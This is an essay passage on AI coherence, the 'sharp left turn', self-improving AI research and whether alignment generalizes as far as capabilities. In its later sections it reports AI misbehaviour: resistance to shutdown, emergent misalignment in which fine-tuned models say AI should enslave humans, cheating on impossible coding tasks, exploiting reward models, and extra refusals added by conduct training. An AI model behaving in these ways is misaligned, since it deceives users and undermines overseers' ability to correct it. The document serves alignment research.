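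This was a survey of opinion, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. We may also find clever agents harder to understand and mistake that for incoherence. A less coherent agent also isn't necessarily less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the share it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 1 to 3 while the share falls from 80% to 50%, effective capability still rises from 0.8 to 1.5.

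Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if it picks a different answer each time. The team called variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". They used exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to measure it in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025.

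The share rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had more variance. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share for every model except Sonnet 4. This fits the benefit from reasoning that Ajayi and colleagues found, since a larger budget can let a model catch its mistakes, even if an unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is confused.

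The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. In larger networks, bias shrank faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

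The forum writer RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A nearly perfect model whose few errors are random counts as very incoherent, and a rock counts as perfectly coherent. The programming measure makes the problem easy to see. If a model passes a software test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so variance's share of the error is

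p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

A model whose pass rate rises from 10% to 60% therefore becomes six times as "incoherent" on that test. One researcher, replying for the team, agreed that the word had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

The finding about length holds up better. A commenter called it trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes, but it concerns the share of error that varies between attempts, which would be low if models failed long tasks the same way every time. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more answers than a short one. If so, the effect might come from the questions rather than the models, but anyone using a model on such questions would still see more varied mistakes.

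Results from these tasks are weaker evidence about a superintelligent system with hidden aims. Sohl-Dickstein replied to critics that trends measured in the types of error models make should predict such a system's failures better than thought experiments do. But exam questions and software tests give a model little reason to pursue a goal of its own, so these experiments would probably miss such a goal if it existed.

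### Steady preferences and erratic work

Mazeika and colleagues and Hägele and colleagues can both be right, because they measured different things. Mazeika's team asked models to choose between two described outcomes, while Hägele's team looked at the results of long chains of steps. If a model makes its usual choice at 99% of steps and nothing corrects the exceptions, it will look very consistent on single questions, but only about 37% of its 100-step runs will go as usual. A model with a stable ranking of outcomes may also be bad at keeping track of a plan, since that skill could lag behind the others if intelligence is a bundle of skills.

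Developers want to remove this weakness, since customers pay for AI that can finish long jobs. As they succeed, variance should decrease on the tasks they train for. Hägele and colleagues warn that if the training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting error will remain as other errors shrink. A system that gets better at long tasks could therefore go from behaving erratically to reliably pursuing a mistaken objective.

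The two kinds of failure require different precautions. A coherent system with the wrong goal makes the same mistake on every attempt, so repeating the task doesn't help. It may also behave well until its goal conflicts with people's interests, which makes the wrong goal hard to detect in tests. Developers would have to find out what goal the training produced and change it, or prevent the system from taking actions that could do great harm.

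An incoherent system causes accidents. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Averaging several attempts can reduce this kind of error. If bias² and variance are both 0.1, averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 0.025 and leaves the bias unchanged, so the total error falls from 0.2 to 0.125. But averaging can't undo an action that has already deleted a database, so such systems need checks before irreversible steps. Even if only one task in 100,000 goes badly wrong, a system that handles ten million tasks a day will cause about 100 accidents daily.

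A much stronger party can overpower weaker ones even if it is incoherent. Divided governments have conquered peoples who were far more united. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. For a system with uneven skills, we can ask both questions about each kind of situation. A model might be erratic at managing an office and relentless at breaking into computers, and an average over all its tasks would hide the combination that matters most, which is high coherence and high influence in the same situation.

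## Could a bundle of skills still produce a sudden jump in ability?

A system that has little influence today may gain more later. In 2022, Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which some AI will at some point begin to work very well far outside its training while its alignment fails to keep up. He expected the AI to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, probably without specific training in its most impressive feats.

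Soares pictures ability as a well that AI systems slide into. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system that developers push hard enough will end up with much the same general methods, whatever they train it on. A system doesn't need to master these methods to become very capable. Humans are poor reasoners by any absolute standard, but our machines fly faster and higher than any bird. Soares adds that the prediction doesn't depend on an AI rewriting its own code, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

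Victoria Krakovna and three colleagues split this prediction into separate claims. The core claims are that an AI's abilities will spread to many domains nobody trained it for, that alignment methods that worked earlier will then fail, and that people won't manage to intervene. They treat as optional the claims that abilities in different domains spread at the same time and that they do so in a jump. The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn*, a short reference entry, also defines the scenario without mentioning speed.

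Whether alignment would fail to keep up with a jump in ability is a separate question. The claims about ability depend most on intelligence being a general capacity. If a single ability produces good performance everywhere, raising it improves physics, hacking and persuasion together, but if intelligence is a bundle of skills, we need another reason to expect them to improve at once.

### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

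Yudkowsky and Soares both appeal to the difference between humans and other apes, an argument given in full on the reference page *General Intelligence*. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, and our brains are only about three times as large. Bees build hives by instinct and beavers build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb inside. Evolution never selected anyone for landing probes on Mars or proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but the only species that can do one can also do the other. So humans must have something chimpanzees lack that helps with a huge range of tasks.

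This argument doesn't rely on g, which describes differences between people. Someone trying to build the first airplane would ask how birds stay in the air at all, and wouldn't learn much from studying why some pigeons fly better than others.

But we can't tell from the argument what the difference consists of. According to the same page, it is some set of new algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources, and nobody knows how many such things there are. A limited set of widely shared processes, as in process overlap theory, would fit that description just as well as a single general capacity.

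Quintin Pope (2023) goes further in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* and argues that culture explains the human jump without a new mental core. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry information forward. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture passes on only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge will accumulate about 100,000 times faster than evolution can improve the genes. On this account, our ancestors' brains had been improving gradually, and the jump came when they found a way to keep what they had learned.

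Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable gain left to make. They use most of their computing power to train the model itself, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result, and then making one small change to the design. Each leading model also uses far more computing power than the last, so reusing all the computation from earlier models would help only modestly.

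The timing of human history fits this explanation fairly well. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so whatever changed in the brain took a long time to have large effects.

One reply to Pope is that other animals could also pass on learning. In parts of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another animal do the same thing, which should help it copy its parents. If animals could already pass on a lot, something else must have set off the runaway growth of human culture. It may have been a small innovation, such as symbolic language. We don't know what it was, so we can't rule out that AI developers will stumble on something similar.

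The ability to retain new knowledge is an obvious candidate for a skill that could produce a sudden jump. If you explain something new to a language model, it will usually have no trace of the explanation in the next conversation unless outside software saves it. If a company found a good way for millions of copies of a model to keep and share what they learned at work, their knowledge might build up much faster than before, without any copy becoming a better reasoner.

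Pope's account therefore weakens the case for a general capacity more than it weakens the case for a jump. If culture caused the human jump, then humans became enormously more capable because one obstacle disappeared, while their brains stayed roughly the same.

### Deep patterns and shallow ones

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how good an AI could become at one kind of work without becoming dangerous at others. Yudkowsky argued that tasks which look unrelated often depend on the same underlying mechanisms. He said nobody could build a system that was very good at driving red cars but nowhere near able to drive blue ones. He thought that humans prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people, so those who don't know how this reasoning works will underestimate how easily skill at one task turns into skill at the others.

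Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, replied that ignorance can mislead us in the other direction, because we tend to lump different human abilities together until we know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens. Someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any mind able to see could also hear.

They also disagreed about GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. Yudkowsky considered it a mass of memorized shallow patterns and suspected that making such networks bigger would not be enough to reach general intelligence. In written comments after the debate, Ngo proposed a continuum between memorizing patterns and modeling the world. To memorize more patterns, he argued, a system has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, and when the patterns come from the real world, this gradually builds a model of it. Ngo also doubted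 that the human brain's basic algorithms had changed much, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and the two lineages separated fairly recently. Larger brains, some small adaptations and a much richer culture could explain the gap in ability. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so Ngo didn't expect it to give later systems another large boost.

Ngo gave the example of an AI that developers train to do experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might become excellent at interpreting data and still forget what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky responded with the example of a model called Transformer-XL, which he recalled had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised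 by a hundredfold one. Here they disagreed about how far a skill extends beyond its training, which experiments can measure.

Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming and many other kinds of professional work while it was still far from general. Yudkowsky objected to parts of this but was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, but both views allowed for that, so we can't tell from it who was right. The unevenness of current models favors Ngo's view somewhat. Models that solve famous problems in mathematics still do poorly at planning a research project, which we wouldn't expect if the two skills were as similar as red and blue cars. The transfer experiments suggest that some pairs of skills are that similar and many are not.

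### Is generality all or nothing?

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) defends a much sharper division, in which a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. The main analogy is Turing-completeness. A computer is Turing-complete if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Some extremely simple machines meet this standard, but a pocket calculator doesn't, however fast it gets. Ruthenis thinks minds are similarly divided into those that can form new abstractions in any domain and reason with them, and those that can only apply routines they already have.

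Ruthenis placed the language models of 2023 in the second group. If you tell such a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that name. Ruthenis explains that the model has a ready-made routine for variables, with a slot for the name, and similar routines for physics, philosophy and imitating Genghis Khan. A truly general system would invent new routines. Ruthenis allows that this ability might be weak when it first forms, with existing routines overriding it most of the time, so the visible jump could come some time after the internal change.

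A commenter on the essay points out that the threshold for Turing-completeness is very low. A handful of simple rules is enough, and there is no higher threshold. If thinking works the same way, AI systems may have crossed that threshold decades ago and improved gradually since.

The analogy is also weak because Turing-completeness concerns what a machine could compute eventually, not how quickly or how well. A universal computer made from a few simple rules might take years to do a sum that a calculator does instantly. So even if there is a sharp line between general and non-general minds, crossing it needn't cause a jump in practical ability.

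Ruthenis also argued that nobody could build a system that was superhuman at a "safe" subject such as math and limited elsewhere, because original mathematics requires forming new abstractions, and a system that can do that also has the basic machinery for deception and strategy. The models of 2026 cast doubt on this claim, since they produce original mathematics and still misjudge what a user is asking for. Ruthenis could answer that they have the general machinery but use it badly outside math. That may be true, but then a system's skill profile is a better guide to what it can do now than whether it is general.

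John Wentworth gives a more modest argument for general intelligence, based on efficiency. Within two years, one of Wentworth's acquaintances had to build a prototype of an office, deal with neighbors' complaints about a party and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. Each job like these allows an enormous number of possible actions, yet people usually succeed after trying very few. Wentworth concludes that people can't be relying only on special tricks learned by trial and error.

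A control panel with 30 on-off switches has about 1.07 billion combinations. If only one works, trying them at random would take a lifetime. Someone who finds a way to test each switch separately needs at most 30 tests. If a person solves many different panels this quickly, we can infer that they have some method for breaking problems into parts.

One objection is that culture supplies most of these methods, so individuals don't need much general ability. Wentworth replies that the society must then have found the methods efficiently, because trying everything would be too slow for a society as well. This is a good answer to the claim that human intelligence is just a pile of tricks, but it doesn't show that there is only one general method. Breaking a problem into parts, spotting an analogy and checking one's own work are useful almost everywhere, and a system could acquire them separately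 and at different times.

### How a bundle can jump

A bundle can also improve suddenly if many tasks are waiting for the same missing skill. Suppose that running a research project requires reading the literature, designing experiments, writing code, analyzing data and keeping track of the work over several weeks. An AI succeeds at each of the first four with a probability of 0.99, but at keeping track with a probability of only 0.1. If the project fails whenever any part fails, and the parts fail independently, the chance of success is

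0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.096

or about 10%. If the last skill rises to 0.99 as well, the chance of success becomes 95%. The average of the five skills rises only from 0.81 to 0.99, so an index based on the average would show an improvement of about a fifth while the success rate went up tenfold.

Other tasks would respond differently to the same improvement:

| Task | Success before | Success after |
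|---|---|---|
| Needs all five skills | 10% | 95% |
| Needs only the four strong skills | 96% | 96% |
| Needs all five, plus a sixth skill at 0.1 | 1% | 10% |

Every task held back mainly by poor tracking improves at once. From the outside, this could look just like a rise in general capacity, but short tasks don't improve at all, and tasks that also require another weak skill remain mostly out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, where a system's progress in many domains depends on one specific skill. They suggest that the system might be missing an understanding of its own situation, which would let it use what it already knows for planning.

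Multiplying the skills doesn't by itself make progress sudden. In this example, the chance of success is proportional to the weak skill, so it jumps only if that skill suddenly improves. This can happen when developers add a tool, find a better training method or change the software around a model, as with GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3.

Jumps can also come from steady progress if a task uses the same skill many times. In a comment on the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman suggested that fewer errors per step could have outsized effects in programming, engineering, management and persuasion. If a job has 500 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets 99% of steps right will finish less than 1% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right will finish about 61% of the time. That improvement would barely show on a test of single steps. Reliability is also about as general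 as a skill can be, since almost every long job depends on it.

Tasks behave this way only under three conditions. First, each skill has to be necessary, so that strength in one can't make up for failure in another. Second, nobody else can be available to supply the missing skill. If a human assistant keeps the records, the AI in the example already succeeds 96% of the time. Third, failure has to have serious consequences or be hard to detect. A system that proves theorems 10% of the time can try 30 times, and if the attempts are independent, it has a 96% chance of at least one success. A computer can check each proof, so the failures do little harm. A surgeon or a burglar doesn't get 30 attempts, so a single weak skill matters much more in their work.

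This kind of jump is easier to foresee than one caused by a new general capacity, because the weak skill is visible beforehand. Testers who measure the five skills separately will see that one is at 0.1. They can also supply the weak skill themselves, for example by having a person keep track of the project, and observe how well the AI handles the rest. This gives them an idea of what the system could do once developers fix the weakness. If the system would then be dangerous, preparations should come before the fix.

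However, testers have to know which skills a task requires, and they often can't learn this from scores on whole tasks. That was probably also the problem with the all-skills-required version of the four-axis index. Two weaknesses are also harder to find than one. In the last row of the table, fixing the tracking problem raises success from 1% to only 10%, so a developer might conclude that tracking hardly mattered. Fixing the second weakness would then produce a jump the developer didn't expect.

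### Could skill at AI research raise the rest?

Skill at AI research might have a special place in the bundle, because an AI that had it could improve its own weak skills or build a successor without those weaknesses. This is the idea behind Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines, and the philosopher David Chalmers showed in *The Singularity* (2010) that the argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence.

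Chalmers replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity we care about that is correlated with G, so that a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H. If people can build a system with more G than they have, that system can build one with still more, and so on. Unless something interferes, G grows enormously and H grows with it. Chalmers suggests that G might be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning.

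The proportionality matters. If every system is 10% better at building AI than the one before it, the fiftieth successor will be about 117 times as good as the original. If the improvements instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no successor will ever be more than about 21% better than the original.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the gains to shrink. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Physical resources such as energy also set limits. Exponential growth in computing power has tended to produce only roughly linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess.

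The last point is hard to assess because equal steps on a chess rating scale, like those on Epoch's index, may not be equal steps in ability. The point about ideas is stronger, but success in AI research, unlike in chip design, can increase the supply of researchers. Suppose each doubling of an AI's research skill takes three times as much work as the one before. If each doubling also lets the AI do four times as much work per month, the next doubling will take three quarters as long. If it lets the AI do only twice as much, the next doubling will take one and a half times as long. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, and knowing that ideas get harder to find doesn't tell us which is.

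Thorstad also argues that a process can go only as fast as its slowest part, an objection that fits the bundle view particularly well. AI research includes writing code, choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If coding takes up 80% of researchers' time and AI makes it 100 times faster, the work as a whole becomes less than five times faster, because the other tasks still take as long as before.

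But removing a bottleneck can also produce a sudden jump. If AI later became 100 times faster at the other 20% too, research would go from about five times its original speed to 100 times. Someone who had watched coding ability rise rapidly for years with only modest effects on the pace of research might be badly unprepared for the jump.

Even if G took off, we would still need a reason to expect H to follow. Practice in one subject often does little for others, so an AI that becomes a better AI researcher won't automatically become better at biology or diplomacy. But it could work on those skills deliberately, as human developers do now, by writing practice problems, building simulations and designing training runs for each skill in turn. Even in a fully contingent world, where every skill takes separate work, an AI that did this work very fast could improve many skills in a short time.

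How quickly this happened would depend on how easily the AI could find out whether it was succeeding. A drug trial, for example, can't run faster than the patients' bodies respond. Pope accepts that AI doing AI research, or deliberately gathering its own training data, could bring very fast progress. But Pope expects the gains to be less general than in human history, because there is no reason to expect a sudden jump in breadth unless the training data also becomes broader. An AI that set up its own biology experiments, for instance, might improve quickly at biology without understanding people any better.

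### Evidence from 2026

Some of this feedback is already visible. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

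This is the best public evidence that AI research skill has begun to amplify itself, though outsiders can't check all of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. A doubled pace also doesn't show that the pace will keep rising, since AI may have sped up the easy parts of the work once, leaving the remaining parts to set the limit. In a securities filing later that month, Anthropic reported that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

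METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where success is easiest to check, so it is better evidence about G than about H. AI research also needs the skills that models lacked on Epoch AI's own work, such as picking out the most important findings, and those skills could be the bottleneck.

Forecasters disagree widely about how soon AI will surpass human experts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20%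 chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May expected even slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century. These forecasts aren't directly comparable, because they concern different milestones and the panel answered before much of the year's progress in mathematics.

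The AI Futures Project's forecast leaves very little time between AI replacing the best AI researchers and AI beating experts at nearly everything. That is plausible if the remaining skills depend mostly on work that AI researchers can do on a computer, but much less so if many of them require slow feedback from laboratories, patients or customers. We could start to test this by repeating METR's measurement on tasks without clear tests of success, such as those in Epoch's study. If progress on those tasks had also doubled, the other skills in the bundle would probably follow soon after.

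## Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

Yudkowsky expects that an AI system that becomes competent in a new field usually won't behave well there. *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far". Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, calls this one of the most central technical challenges of alignment. Both were thinking of abilities that spread suddenly, but the claim would also matter if abilities spread slowly, because a gap between competence and good behavior could still grow.

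### Why reality might correct beliefs and leave goals alone

An AI with a false belief about bridges will make bad predictions about them, and training will adjust its parameters until the predictions improve. Since there is only one way the world is, Yudkowsky expects systems with very different training to arrive at much the same answers. But two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation earn the same reward, even though they may lead to very different actions later. The cheese-seeking maze network, for example, kept its skill at getting through mazes but sometimes used it to reach the wrong place.

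Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on more of their genes, and the abilities that evolved this way eventually took people to the Moon. But most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky stresses how late this happened. People still had large families long after they began to farm, and then new technology quickly changed many of the conditions that had kept their behavior in line with spreading their genes.

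*AGI Ruin* argues that human feedback is an unreliable way to correct an AI's goals because people make systematic mistakes when they judge its answers. A system that learned perfectly from their ratings would also learn which kinds of bad answers people rate highly.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire AI, adds that a capable system keeps correcting its own beliefs after training. Suppose training leaves an AI with the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with a 2. When it later models a bridge in a storm, its calculations will be inconsistent, and it can find the mistake. Suppose also that training meant to make the AI kind leaves it with a wish to make people depend on it. The AI may notice this wish, but the wish doesn't make any calculation fail, so whether the AI gets rid of it depends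 on what else the AI wants.

The essay also argues that developers can make mistakes in training for capability and still get a more capable model. If they mean to train a model on weather data but accidentally use Spanish Wikipedia, the model will still know more than before. A similar accident in training for good conduct could leave the model with the wrong values.

### Where the argument needs a general capacity

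The difference between beliefs and goals doesn't depend on intelligence being one thing. False beliefs about medicine or bridges lead to failed treatments or collapsed bridges, whether or not medicine and engineering rely on the same ability. But if the skills are separate, each one needs its own feedback from the real world to correct it, and that feedback comes much faster in programming than in business strategy.

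*AGI Ruin* gets from these corrections to competence in every field by adding that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why general intelligence exists at all. Yudkowsky argues that once training has found this core, it works almost anywhere, and he sees no equally simple core for alignment. This step assumes that a general capacity exists. The Goodfire essay makes a milder assumption, that it's difficult to be good at math without being at least somewhat good at thinking in general. The transfer experiments partly support the milder version, since training in one subject sometimes helped a great deal with others and sometimes hardly at all.

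Self-correction also takes skill, and models may be better at it in some fields than in others. A model that tends to stick with its first attempt, as the models in Epoch AI's research tasks did, won't correct many of its own mistakes.

Yudkowsky uses the same assumption to argue that an AI will resist shutdown. Most goals give an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, so teaching it to accept shutdown is like teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold in training, but Yudkowsky expects it to fail on new problems because it conflicts with everything else the system has learned. That is plausible if the system does all its sums with one coherent procedure. But the Llama model that Nikankin and colleagues studied used many small rules, and such a system could store the exception as one more rule. The exception might then last longer, but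 it might also apply only to situations like those in training.

Without a general capacity, we can restate the claim field by field and ask whether good conduct arrives along with competence in each one. Here are two invented systems with the same skills, scored out of ten:

| Field | Competence of both | Conduct of system D | Conduct of system E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving medical advice | 9 | 9 | 9 |
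| Negotiating contracts | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Finding flaws in software | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

On average, good conduct has generalized slightly further than competence in both systems. But D behaves badly only where it can't achieve much, while E behaves badly in a field where it is very capable. An overall comparison of capabilities with alignment would not show this difference.

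This version also suggests where to look for gaps between capabilities and alignment. Feedback from the world improves a system's competence fastest where success is easy to measure, and people can best teach it good conduct where they can see what it is doing. Long software tasks are worrying because a computer can check the final result, but the thousands of steps that led to it may go unread.

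### The case that values carry further than skills

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Millidge, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky. When developers train language models with human feedback, they often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. The essay began with a passing remark in a paper on this method that reward models usually generalize better than the models that write the answers. Millidge thinks this holds more widely, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

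Several kinds of evidence suggest that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. A reward model is often just a small addition to a much larger network, which suggests that the network has already learned most of what it needs to judge answers. People discuss their values constantly, so a model trained on their writing will learn a lot about those values. In mathematics, checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume it is bad and avoid it, but caution alone won't enable an AI to build something it doesn't know how to build.

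The comparison with proofs works only when the judge can see what has to be judged. It may be easy to say whether a world without malaria would be good, but much harder to say whether a 10,000-step plan will lead to that world. *AGI Ruin* similarly argues that people can't work out all the consequences of a powerful AI's plans by reading them.

A bigger problem is that a system can judge well without acting well. Millidge shows fairly convincingly that AI systems will understand human values, but Yudkowsky's argument is about what they will try to do. Millidge acknowledges part of this gap, admitting to not fully understanding how to instill values in systems that act partly from habit and partly from planning. Millidge also warns that a system could find and exploit flaws in its reward model if developers let it optimize against that model without restraint. If intelligence is a bundle of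 skills, moral judgment can be one of a system's strongest skills and still have little influence on how it uses the others.

### How closely people supervise the system

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, argues that much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about supervision. Byrnes describes a loop in which a mind generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. An AI that ran this loop by itself would keep discovering new options, so its motives would have to work in situations that neither it nor its developers had foreseen.

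To illustrate the danger, Byrnes imagines a demigod, Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago to pass on their genes. Ev gave them a taste for sweet food and a drive to explore, tested the design in Africa, and left satisfied. When Ev returns today, people are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring video game worlds, and taking drugs to suppress the appetite Ev gave them. They still have the old drives, but their inventions let them satisfy or change those drives in ways Ev never considered.

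Unlike Ev, who was away the whole time, AI developers can check in. If people review each discovery before the AI builds on it, they can say what they want done with it. Byrnes agrees with the optimists that preferences can extend well beyond abilities. Someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one, and an AI could learn that preference. So Millidge's case is stronger for an AI under close supervision, and Yudkowsky's is stronger for one that runs the loop alone for a long time.

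Byrnes leans toward pessimism, partly because people will want AIs that work alone. An AI chief executive, for example, would have to keep working out new things that nobody could have tested in advance. Byrnes also doubts that an AI would keep us safe just by faithfully following human preferences, since governments already fund research on dangerous viruses.

One commenter replies that Ev gave humans only a few crude drives, while language models learn from court rulings, philosophy books and millions of personal stories. The commenter also expects models to improve in small enough steps for developers to fix problems as they arise. Byrnes answers that the loop hasn't really started yet, so we can't infer from the good behavior of current models whether their motives would survive it.

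Byrnes, too, relies here on something like a general capacity. A flexible sense for which ideas fit together, which Byrnes calls discernment, is supposed to let an AI run the loop in any field. But one of Byrnes's own examples shows that skills can separate even within mathematics. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck had exceptional discernment but felt slow and clumsy next to colleagues who picked up new ideas easily. Byrnes also notes that proof-checking software gives AI perfect feedback in formal mathematics, while law and military strategy have nothing comparable. AI went on to produce its most famous results of 2026 in mathematics. If the loop starts in one field at a time, people could concentrate their supervision on that field, though this might not be enough if bad conduct spreads from there to other fields.

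### When bad conduct spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on others. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, it then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was only about 5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a class, the bad behavior didn't spread, even though the code was the same.

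This effect, called emergent misalignment, also occurs with training data other than code. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Some of the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect at OpenAI. After a model was trained to give bad medical advice, its scores on two health tests fell by 0.35 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores on three tests of conduct outside health, which the training hadn't covered, fell about as much, by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27.

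The most popular explanation is that language models learn to imitate many personas from human writing, and that later training selects among them. Someone who quietly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways too, so training on such code makes a malicious persona more likely. This would explain why the classroom examples were harmless, since a helpful teacher could have written them. Bad behavior is also weaker evidence of bad character when someone asked for it, so the explanation fits a technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to misbehave during training and find that it then misbehaves less without that instruction.

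So a model's behavior in different fields can have a common internal cause. But even the worst of these models gave acceptable answers more than half the time, so the training didn't make them uniformly bad.

### Does good conduct spread as well?

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried the opposite. They wrote conversations that tested fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, in twelve domains from health to law. In 5% of a model's reinforcement learning, they used these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits. A comparison model received only standard training, with the same amount of computing power. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and 3 tests showed a significant decline.

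The researchers trained another model for good conduct using only conversations about health. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average. On impossible programming tasks, which test whether a model cheats, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When the researchers used the original conversations from all twelve domains but rewarded general helpfulness instead of good conduct, they saw no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. The gains therefore came from rewarding good conduct and not just from the topics of the conversations.

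Some of the improvement came from extra caution. The model that practiced all the traits refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore also looked only at cases where neither model refused, and found better scores on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.11. But seven of the 20 tests measured traits the model had practiced. The average gain was about 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other thirteen. The gain was 0.002 on a test of scheming, and the score fell slightly on a test of deception in the model's written reasoning.

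So good conduct can spread, but we can't tell from this study whether it spreads as far as bad conduct. The bad medical advice caused much larger changes than the good health training did, but the researchers used different training methods for the two, and several scores started so high that they had little room to rise.

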